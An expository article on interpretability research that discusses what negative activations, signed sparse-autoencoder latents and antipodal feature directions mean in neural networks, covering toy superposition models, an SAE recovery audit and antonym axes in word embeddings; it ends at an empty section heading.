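# Opposing features and the meaning of negative activations in neural networks

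## What a negative activation can mean

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. The usual method is to collect the inputs that make an activation large and look for what they have in common. Many activations can also be negative, and this method doesn't explain what the negative values mean.

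In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) fed a language model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used the word "man" or "woman", and looked at one learned unit of a kind called a latent (defined below). Its value was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". The unit could stand for gender, with male at one end and female at the other. But a unit that responds to the word "man" and is slightly negative on everything else, including "table", would give the same two readings. So would a unit that is positive on "man" and negative mostly on punctuation, if it also happened to be negative on "woman". Telling these apart takes many more inputs, chosen without gender in mind, and an experiment in which someone changes the unit's value and observes what the model writes.

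### Neurons, features and latents

A unit's activation is its value on a given input. A neuron first computes its pre-activation, $u = w \cdot x + b$, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to $u$ to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, returns $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token they keep a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one layer in simplified form as

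$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell ,$$

where the attention term moves information between tokens and the MLP term comes from a block of neurons that works on each token separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the same sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word for places where the architecture singles out individual coordinates, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each. Nothing singles them out in the residual stream: one could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix, undo this in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Flipping the sign of one coordinate is a special case, so the sign of a lone residual-stream coordinate has no meaning of its own.

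Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The working hypothesis is that each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, so that an activation vector is roughly a sum $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference if few features are present at once.

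A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations to recover such directions. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$ (16,384 entries in one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B), and each entry is a latent. A latent has an encoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects it, and a decoder direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $f$ at zero. Some papers call the latents themselves features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model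 operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. That usage seems safer, since whether a latent matches a feature is often in dispute.

The function $\sigma$ determines which signs are possible. In most SAEs it is ReLU or a similar function, so every latent is zero or positive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that this non-negativity constraint confines the reconstructions to a cone. A latent can add its decoder direction but not subtract it, so moving the reconstruction the opposite way requires another latent. Without the constraint, a latent can be signed, meaning that it can either add or subtract its decoder direction. The man/woman latent is signed because it comes from AbsTopK, an SAE that keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign.

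Classical sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in 1996, used signed coefficients. Hoyer recounts in *Non-negative sparse coding* that features in such a code can cancel each other by subtraction, which Lee and Seung considered a strange way to build a whole out of parts. Their non-negative matrix factorisation learned lips, noses and eyes from pictures of faces. Hoyer combined sparse coding with this non-negativity constraint, also citing the fact that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Signed data then needed preparation, so one experiment in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* first splits image contrast into a positive (ON) channel and a negative (OFF) channel, much as the retina does. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave their language-model SAE a ReLU encoder. They preferred an SAE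 to stronger dictionary-learning methods partly because it resembles the model's own MLP layers, and so should not recover features that the model cannot access. This argument for a weaker encoder does not settle whether a feature can be negative. Non-negative coefficients are still the standard assumption in 2026, although AbsTopK and the SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) have returned to signed ones.

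### Several things called negative

A neuron's pre-activation can be negative. If ReLU follows, −0.3 and −30 both become 0 and the next layer receives the same thing in either case. The inputs that produce −30 may well have something in common, but all that reaches the rest of the network is that the neuron is off. (The −30 does leave more for other inputs to overcome before the neuron turns on.)

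Many language models use smoother functions that can output small negative values. GELU multiplies $u$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$, and SiLU multiplies it by $1/(1+e^{-u})$. As $u$ falls below zero, both outputs drop to a minimum, about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, and then rise back towards zero. A negative output is therefore a poor guide to the pre-activation. Pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5 both give a GELU output of about −0.10, and −4 gives almost zero. How much trained models use this narrow range is an empirical question.

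A negative coefficient on a direction is a different thing, because no function has clipped it. If a residual-stream vector contains −2 times a direction $d$, the later layers receive a vector that really is displaced that way. Zhu and colleagues argue that for a two-way concept the sign is what counts. When the context calls for a monarch, the sign along a gender direction settles whether "king" or "queen" fits. Measuring such a coefficient is harder than it looks, though. The simple way is to take the dot product of the activation vector $h$ with the feature's direction, and for directions of length one Zhao shows that this gives

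$$\langle d_i, h\rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle d_i, d_j\rangle\, a_j .$$

Suppose feature $i$ is absent, and another feature, whose direction has cosine −0.3 with $d_i$, is present at strength 5. The reading is then −1.5. This negative value comes from interference due to superposition and is not evidence of an opposite of feature $i$.

Sometimes "negative" only means lower than average. If a neuron averages 4 and has an activation of 3 on some input, a researcher who first centres the data by subtracting the mean will record −1. This matters for ablation, which removes a unit's contribution to see what depends on it. Setting this neuron to zero lowers its activation by 3, whereas setting it to its mean raises it by 1. Two groups could therefore both report ablating the neuron on that input, even though they changed its activation in opposite directions.

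Finally, the weight between two units can be negative. A unit at +2 with a weight of −0.5 to the next unit lowers that unit's pre-activation by 1. This is inhibition, and it requires no negative activation. A unit at −2 with the same weight raises the pre-activation by 1. So a network of strictly non-negative units can still contain a lot of inhibition, and in a network with signed units a negative activation may excite the next unit. Zhao applies the same idea across many steps of computation, calling a feature inhibitory for an output when the derivative of the output with respect to the feature is negative. "Inhibition" can also mean an input that lowers a unit below its resting value, which is the sense most familiar from neuroscience.

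### Where zero is

The sign of an activation depends on where zero is set. Suppose a model's activations along some direction measure 5 on "man", 3 on "table" and 1 on "woman".

| Zero placed at | "man" | "table" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The rows describe the same activations. In the top row the unit looks like something present in every word and strongest in "man". In the middle row it looks like a gender axis, and in the bottom row like a detector for the absence of men. An SAE's bias terms can absorb the difference, since for any constant $c$

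$$a\,d + b_{\text{dec}} = (a - c)\,d + (b_{\text{dec}} + c\,d) .$$

With $c = 3$, the word "man" goes from $5d$ to $2d$, the bias gains $3d$, and the reconstruction does not change. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) accordingly treats the decoder bias as a centring term, the point from which the SAE measures everything else.

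Good reconstruction therefore cannot determine where the zero lies, but sparsity can. If most tokens resemble "table", a zero at 3 keeps the latent off for most of the text, and any other placement keeps it on nearly everywhere. The zero of a well-trained SAE is roughly the value that inputs usually take, so it is somewhat meaningful, but it depends on the training text. On a corpus in which nearly every token measured 5, sparsity would move the zero to 5, and "man" would no longer activate the latent.

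Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work out a related case exactly. Their idealised neurons cannot go negative, and must encode a variable $I$, in a form that a linear readout can recover, at the least cost in activity and connection weights. The best code is sometimes a single channel that rises with $I$. At other times it splits into ON neurons that rise with $I$ and OFF neurons that fall. The single channel wins when

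$$\mathrm{Prob}(I = 0) > \frac{\langle I \rangle^2}{\langle I^2 \rangle} ,$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. Take a variable that is zero on a share $q$ of inputs and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-q)$, and the switch comes at $q = 3/7$, or about 43%. Below that share there are two opposed groups of neurons and above it there is one, though what $I$ stands for is the same throughout. The model describes energy-saving neurons and not SAEs, but it is a good reason not to infer a two-sided concept from the mere existence of an opposed pair.

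With a signed latent, even the choice of which side to call positive is free. Reverse the encoder direction, the encoder bias and the decoder direction together. The activation goes from $a$ to $-a$, and the contribution to the reconstruction goes from $a\,d$ to $(-a)(-d)$, which is the same vector. AbsTopK selects latents by absolute value, so the same ones stay active as well. The training loss has no preference between the two versions, and the accidents of the training run settle which word comes out positive. A researcher who inspects only the strongest positive inputs could label the latent "male" after one run and "female" after another. (The reversal does not work on a ReLU latent, which would become active on inputs where it used to be off. That is a different latent.)

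### Three claims about opposites

Calling two directions, or the two sides of one latent, "opposites" can be a claim about geometry, meaning or effects, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The geometric claim is that the directions are antipodal, with a cosine similarity near −1. This can be determined from the weights alone. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. A latent with an exactly reversed partner scores 1, and most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. For a signed latent, the geometric claim is trivial because $d$ and $-d$ have a cosine of −1 by arithmetic, so it gives no information about concepts such as "man" and "woman".

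The evidence that a unit's positive and negative sides have opposite meanings, like hot and cold, is the inputs that activate each side. These inputs should come from ordinary text, because sentence pairs built to differ only in gender will make many units look like gender units. The man/woman pairs are therefore only a start. It also helps to keep whoever describes each side's list of inputs from knowing which lists belong together, and to include mismatched lists as a baseline, since a determined reader can find some contrast between almost any two lists.

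Showing that a direction has opposite effects requires intervening on the model. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers can test for opposite effects by adding the vector, then subtracting it, and checking whether the same measured behaviour moves in opposite directions, and by more than it does for random vectors of the same length. Bricken and colleagues call a decomposition useful only if one can interpret when a feature is active, interpret what changing it does downstream, and find the two consistent.

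None of these claims implies the others. Concepts with opposite meanings need not have opposite directions. For example, if one coordinate represents "is about temperature" and another represents which end of the scale, "hot" could be at (2, 1) and "cold" at (2, −1). The cosine between them is +0.6. Subtracting their average, (2, 0), changes it to −1, so the geometry also depends on the choice of zero.

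Opposite directions don't need to have opposite meanings either. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) plots the inputs that activate one latent and finds words like "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other, which are unrelated rather than opposite. Sun and colleagues describe an antipodal pair of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B whose meanings seem to change with the text. In one text, the two latents seem to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, they seem to track healthcare and a press conference. Steering towards either latent tends to move the model's continuation towards whatever that latent tracks in that text. A language model was used to judge which latent a continuation matched, and its answer was uncertain in 4% of cases when its examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from elsewhere.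 Steering therefore works in both directions, but the two latents don't have a fixed pair of meanings.

Opposite directions can also fail to have opposite effects, because the downstream layers are not linear. For example, a later neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ from the coefficient $a$ on some direction. At $a = 0$ its output is 0. Adding the direction once raises the output to 1, but subtracting it once leaves the output at 0. Any effect of the subtraction therefore comes through other neurons, which may be unrelated to the behaviour that the addition changed.

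A signed latent can have effects in both directions even when its positive and negative sides don't have recognisably opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides of a signed latent. But when they intervened on the latents, a single signed latent worked as a control in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not.

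## Unrelated features placed in opposite directions in small trained networks

Two features can have opposite directions even when neither means anything. The clearest case is a small network that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. Its inputs are lists of random numbers, and each entry $x_i$ serves as a feature. The entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the entries are independent, so no two features are related, as opposites or in any other way.

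The network squeezes $n$ features into a hidden layer with only $m$ numbers, where $m < n$, and then rebuilds them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance. The network applies a ReLU only to its outputs, so hidden values can be negative but outputs cannot.

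### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and a single hidden number. One solution is $W = [1, -1]$ with no bias, which gives

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x'_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad x'_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden value $h$ | Output $(x'_1, x'_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
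| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Recovery is exact when at most one feature is active. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output falls short by the smaller of the two inputs (0.5 in the third row). In the last row they cancel completely, so the hidden value is the same as when neither feature is active, and no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

This sounds like a bad way to store two features, but the errors are rare. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs. Both are active on $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ of them, or one input in 400, while exactly one is active on 9.5%. The obvious alternative is to give the hidden number to $x_1$ alone and always output the average value of $x_2$. With $p$ for the share of inputs on which a feature is active, the expected squared errors are

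$$\text{drop } x_2:\ \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \approx 0.0160, \qquad \text{antipodal}:\ p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3} \approx 0.0008 .$$

(The $\tfrac{1}{6}$ is the average square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1, and the 2 counts both outputs, which are each off by that smaller value.) The antipodal solution has about one nineteenth of the error, so we should expect training to find it.

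The output ReLU is essential because without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce −0.8 for the second feature instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues show that with the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same encoding for features that are simply on or off. The best linear readout of $h$ explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is on, or about 95% when $p$ is 5%. A researcher who fitted a linear probe to $h$ could therefore wrongly conclude that the network stores both features badly.

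$h$ is positive when feature 1 is present, negative when feature 2 is present, and near zero on most inputs. Its negative values represent feature 2, a different random number that happens to share $h$ with feature 1, and not the opposite or absence of feature 1. Someone who saw only $h$ might also mistake it for a single scale running from feature 1 to its opposite.

Features that point in opposite directions when sparse can point in the same direction when they are active more often. Shi and colleagues relay a calculation by Tom McGrath for the version of this network without a bias. When both features are important and active much of the time, their weights can each end up near $+1/\sqrt{2}$, giving a cosine of +1 instead of the −1 in the sparse case. The features are independent in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often they are active.

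### Larger networks

With five features and two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that at 80% sparsity the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs and the network did not represent the fifth. At 90% sparsity, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network averaged half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsities, because its features formed antipodal pairs. At other sparsities, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and more complicated shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to the toy model.

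Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) generalize the argument in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They consider $m$ features stored in $m$ perpendicular directions, and add one more feature exactly opposite to one of them. The benefit is roughly proportional to how often the new feature is active, while the harm is proportional to how often both features in the opposing pair are active together. If features are independent and each is active with probability $p$, the harm is of order $p^2$, so for sparse features, adding the extra feature is always better than leaving it out. This proves that perpendicular storage is not the best option, but doesn't prove that antipodal storage is.

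These small-network results also don't imply that large language models contain many such pairs. Guo and colleagues associate antipodal pairs and polygons with cases where the number of active features and the number of dimensions are both small. Existing theory treats feature directions in large networks as nearly perpendicular, each overlapping slightly with very many others. If two features point in exactly opposite directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, that probably needs some further explanation.

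### When opposites would end up here too

This argument depends only on how often the features are active together, not on what they mean, so antipodal directions are no evidence of opposite meanings. But features with opposite meanings often can't be active together, and then the penalty in Guo and colleagues' calculation is zero. Elhage and colleagues tested this case with two sets of two features in two dimensions, where only one feature in a set could be active at a time. The trained networks put the two features in each set in opposite directions.

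If a network had one feature for "this object is hot" and another for "this object is cold", and had too few dimensions to give every feature its own, an antipodal pair would be a natural result. But many unrelated things also exclude each other. A word is rarely both French and Korean, so the features for those two languages would suit an antipodal pair just as well. Some opposites also tend to appear together, as "hot" and "cold" do in a passage about taps. In the same experiments, features that were active together had perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions and neighbouring directions when there weren't.

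In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 12 features whose correlations run in a cycle, like those of the months. With 12 hidden dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. With 6 to 10, the network arranged anti-correlated features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with fewer than 6 it arranged all 12 features in a circle. They then trained networks to reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a chunk of Wikipedia text. Under strong compression, or with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), words clustered by topic, and the overlap between related words became useful because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

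Weight decay discourages antipodal storage because each feature needs a direction of length about one, so the total squared weight grows with the number of features. A solution that relies on correlations needs a total of only about $m$. Real language models are usually trained with weight decay on heavily correlated text, which is another reason to doubt that they store many unrelated features in antipodal pairs.

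In one trained network, the two ends of an axis do have opposite meanings. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction of one American city from another, such as north-west or south-east. It learned the cities' coordinates as directions, and linear probes for them reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 on held-out cities. The full network was 98% accurate. Accuracy fell to 93% when only those directions were kept and to 22% when they were removed. East and west share an axis in this network because comparing coordinates solves the task, not because the network is short of room. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to exploit.

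The inputs in between help to tell the two cases apart. A city halfway along the axis really is halfway between east and west, whereas $h = 0$ in the two-feature network usually means that nothing is there. (A sparse autoencoder can add antipodal directions of its own, by splitting one frequently active variable into a positive and a negative part, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains.)

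### An audit of sparse autoencoders on a toy network

In a toy network the true directions are known, so researchers can check whether an SAE finds them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this for a network with 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and each successive feature was 10% less important. The trained network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

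Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden layer. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest pre-activations, pass them through a ReLU and set everything else to zero. One SAE had $k = 4$ and recovered features well, and another had $k = 13$ and was deliberately poor. For each feature, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the feature's true direction, and counted 0.90 or more as a recovery. Three tests followed:

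- Present the feature alone 500 times and count how often the matched latent is active.
- Set the latent to zero on those inputs, and compare the drop in the feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.
- With the feature absent, force the latent to a fixed value, using the sign of the match, and make the same comparison for the rise.

In the $k = 4$ SAE, all 22 features passed the 0.90 threshold, but two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present. For example, the best match for feature 8 was latent 78, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but latent 78 was not active on any of the 500 inputs that contained feature 8. Latent 78 was also the best match for feature 1, and it was active on every input that contained feature 1.

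This happens because features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions in the toy network, with a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 points along feature 1, so feature 8 gives it a negative pre-activation, which the ReLU sets to zero. Removing the latent then changes nothing, and Bal classes the match as causally inert.

Steering gave the reverse result. When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average, because subtracting the decoder direction of latent 78 is the same as adding the direction of feature 8. The SAE's encoder can never produce the negative value that this intervention sets.

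Bal counts five antipodal pairs of this kind, two in the good SAE and three in the poor one. Because both SAEs were trained on the same network, these involve only three distinct pairs of features (0 and 5, 1 and 8, 2 and 4). All the results come from one seed. The mechanism is still convincing because it follows from the signs, but the percentages are less so. The abstract reports that up to 77% of features that pass the recovery bar are inert. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of all 22 matches were inert, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as above the bar. In the later run, 18 features passed and three of them were inert.

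More importantly, Bal does not report whether another latent is active for feature 8, though it seems likely that one is. If nothing in the SAE responded to feature 8, this would add about $0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.017$ to the reconstruction error, assuming the feature's direction has length about one. That is more than the total error of the $k = 4$ SAEs in Bal's earlier runs, which was about 0.011. A second latent with a cosine of, say, 0.999 with feature 8 would be enough to reconstruct it, and the matching rule would still pick latent 78. In a similar toy setting with mutually exclusive pairs, Wieciech and colleagues found that a non-negative SAE learned one direction per feature, while a signed SAE of half the width learned one per axis. So although latent 78 is useless for monitoring feature 8, another latent in the SAE may work.

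Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using directions for 83 concepts estimated from example prompts. Only seven concepts passed a lowered threshold of 0.5, and for one of them the matched latent was never active. That is too few to say whether antipodal features cause the same problem in a real language model.

### Scoring recovery by absolute cosine

Taking the absolute value is reasonable for a signed latent, whose sign is arbitrary. Shi and colleagues likewise count directions as identified if they are recovered up to order, sign and scale. But the sign matters for a non-negative latent, and ignoring it can count a failed recovery as a success.

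Scoring by absolute cosine can credit an SAE with a feature it doesn't detect. In the two-feature network, an SAE with a single non-negative latent whose decoder direction is +1 has an absolute cosine of 1 with both features. It scores two out of two, even though the latent is zero on every input that contains only feature 2. Keeping the sign gives cosines of +1 and −1 and a score of one out of two.

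*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, still scores recovery by absolute cosine, with a one-to-one matching between latents and features. The matching stops one latent from getting credit for two features, but a latent can get credit for a feature it points away from. The benchmark also measures how many latents track different features, again by best absolute cosine. If two features are antipodal and an SAE correctly has one latent for each, both latents could be assigned to the same feature, which would lower the SAE's score.

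*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute cosine similarity to decide whether SAEs from different random seeds have learned the same features. By this measure, two latents that point in opposite directions and respond to different inputs can count as a match. Such false matches would have little effect on a benchmark built from random directions, which in hundreds of dimensions are almost never close to antipodal. The risk is greater for SAEs of real language models, which contain antipodal latents.

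Keeping the sign of the cosine fixes most of this and takes no extra computation. Bal learned to keep it because of a bug. The first version of the steering test always pushed latents in the positive direction, so when a match had negative cosine, the output ReLU clipped the effect to exactly zero. Counting how often the matched latent is active when its feature is present would have caught every antipodal case, and it takes only one extra pass through the encoder.

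## Whether words with opposite meanings lie in opposite directions

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The vectors for antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" usually point in similar directions, not opposite ones, because models learn them from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in nearly the same contexts. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, give the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word.

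Antonyms also tend to occur in the same sentence. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) counted how often pairs of words did so in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Its score, $G^2$, is small when two words appear together about as often as chance predicts, and grows with the strength of the association. Adjective antonyms averaged 2,309, compared with 120 for synonyms and 9 for unrelated adjectives. Noun antonyms averaged 11,144, but that average covers only 97 pairs, two of which ("man" and "woman", "child" and "parent") scored above 100,000 each.

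The argument that put mutually exclusive features in opposite directions in toy networks therefore doesn't carry over to antonyms, which often share a sentence.

### Nearly parallel vectors with a useful difference

Two vectors can be nearly parallel and still differ in a useful way. Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector represents the contexts that "hot" and "cold" share, the second represents temperature, and the third represents something else. Let "hot" be $(5, 1, 0)$ and "cold" be $(5, -1, 0)$. Their cosine is $24/26 \approx 0.92$, an angle of about 23 degrees. Their difference is $(0, 2, 0)$, which lies entirely along the temperature coordinate, and their midpoint is $(5, 0, 0)$.

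| Word | Vector | Projection on "hot" minus "cold" | Projection on "hot" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (5, 1, 0) | +1.0 | 5.10 |
| refrigerator | (5, −0.7, 1) | −0.7 | 4.77 |
| cold | (5, −1, 0) | −1.0 | 4.71 |
| soup | (3, 0.6, 2) | +0.6 | 3.06 |

The difference puts the four words in a sensible order, but the vector for "hot" alone ranks "soup" last, below "cold", because the shared first coordinate outweighs the temperature coordinate.

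Any two vectors point in exactly opposite directions when measured from their midpoint, whether they represent "hot" and "cold" or "hot" and "Tuesday". The evidence for an axis therefore has to come from whether other words fall along it in an order that makes sense.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, ran this test on GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors learned from web text. To build a size axis, they averaged the nine differences between the vectors for {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}. They then projected nouns such as animal names onto the axis and compared the results with ratings from 25 people. Over 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation was 0.47, and correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender.

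They also tried each pole alone. The "more" pole (large, big, huge) gave a median correlation of 0.18, and the "less" pole gave 0. If the two poles had pointed in opposite directions, each would have predicted the ratings about as well as the difference did, apart from a reversed sign for the "less" pole. This is fairly direct evidence that antonyms in GloVe do not point in opposite directions, and that subtracting one from the other recovers information that is not clear in either vector alone.

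There is a catch for anyone who wants to interpret the sign of such a projection. For poles $a$ and $b$, the midpoint's dot product with the difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\right),$$

which is zero only if the two vectors have the same length. If "hot" is longer than "cold", a word exactly halfway between them gets a positive reading. Correlations with human ratings don't change when every reading shifts by a constant, so they can be high even if zero is in the wrong place.

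### Twenty-eight axes in language model embeddings

Psychologists were placing words on scales between antonyms before word vectors existed. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. They found that three factors captured most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

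Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the embedding matrices of current language models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 at three sizes. For each of 28 scales they chose ten antonym pairs and averaged the differences, after scaling each to length one:

$$d_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^-\rVert} .$$

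Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. A word's position on a scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d_f$. Difference-of-means steering vectors come from a similar subtraction, but use sets of prompts instead of words.

The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which each word received about 24 ratings on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues used the 301 words that were single tokens in the models. For each scale, they correlated the words' cosines with their average ratings, and the results were between 0.3 and 0.7. These are good correlations for vectors that the model looks up before it has processed any context, though a correlation of 0.3 means the axis accounts for only 9% of the variance in the ratings.

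The scales also overlapped much as they do in people's ratings. The more strongly two scales were correlated in the survey, the higher the cosine between their axes tended to be (correlation of 0.76). When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embedding space to remove such overlaps, agreement with the human ratings fell by about 20%. The overlap therefore seems to carry information, unlike the interference between unrelated features in a toy network.

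A principal components analysis, which looks for the few directions that account for most of the variation, gave three components that held 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were uncorrelated. The first component was clearly evaluation. The second, whose main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, was closer to vividness than to potency. The third was roughly activity.

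Because of this overlap, shifting a word along one axis can have the side effect of changing which words the model associates with it on another. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding along one axis by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and prompted the model to choose which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". Across pairs of scales, the size of the side effect rose roughly in line with the cosine between the two axes. For the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model, the average side effect was about 10 percentage points.

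Part of this is arithmetic, since moving a vector a distance $c$ along one unit axis changes its projection on another by $c$ times their cosine. The experiment also shows that the model's answers change in line with these projections, even after all the nonlinear layers in between. The embeddings of Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

### No single direction for antonymy

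Each of these axes is specific to one scale. There is little evidence that antonymy itself has a direction, which would make "hot" minus "cold" parallel to "rich" minus "poor". Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how parallel such differences are in word2vec, another set of word vectors. The average cosine between the differences of two word pairs was 0.295 for grammatical relations such as singular and plural, and 0.031 for a group of dictionary relations that includes antonyms and synonyms. They did not give a separate average for antonyms, so the low figure could partly reflect the other relations in the group.

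Even antonym pairs for the same property differ in direction only roughly alike. Grand and colleagues found that the difference vector for one pair had an average cosine of 0.533, or an angle of about 58 degrees, with the mean of the other eight for the same property. The corresponding cosine for different properties was 0.095. The method therefore has to average over many pairs, because an axis built from a single pair, such as "hot" minus "cold", will contain a lot that has nothing to do with temperature.

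Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, studied the difference vectors for a published set of antonym and synonym pairs in five embedding models. The cosines between the two words of a pair had similar distributions for antonyms and synonyms. A linear classifier using the difference vectors to tell antonyms from synonyms was right 47% to 52% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

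The linear classifier's failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because antonymy has no order. If "hot" minus "cold" is an antonym difference $D$, then "cold" minus "hot" is also an antonym difference, $-D$. A linear score that is high for $D$ is low for $-D$, so if the order within each pair is arbitrary, a linear classifier would fail even if all antonyms differed along the same line.

A small neural network does not have this limitation, since it can learn that both ends of a line count as antonyms. On the same difference vectors, with no word shared between training and test pairs, Luisto's small network reached 64% to 85% accuracy. When words could appear in both sets, it reached 81% to 91%, so some of that accuracy probably came from memorizing individual words. If a single line separated antonyms from synonyms, the network should have done better than 65% on word2vec. Luisto also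 cites earlier work suggesting that antonyms differ on a few important dimensions, which vary from pair to pair.

(The title refers to a curious spiral that appeared when Luisto flattened the difference vectors onto a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Classifiers did much better after this step, but UMAP had already processed the test pairs along with the rest. Luisto has no explanation for the spiral.)

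### Two probing studies that seem to disagree

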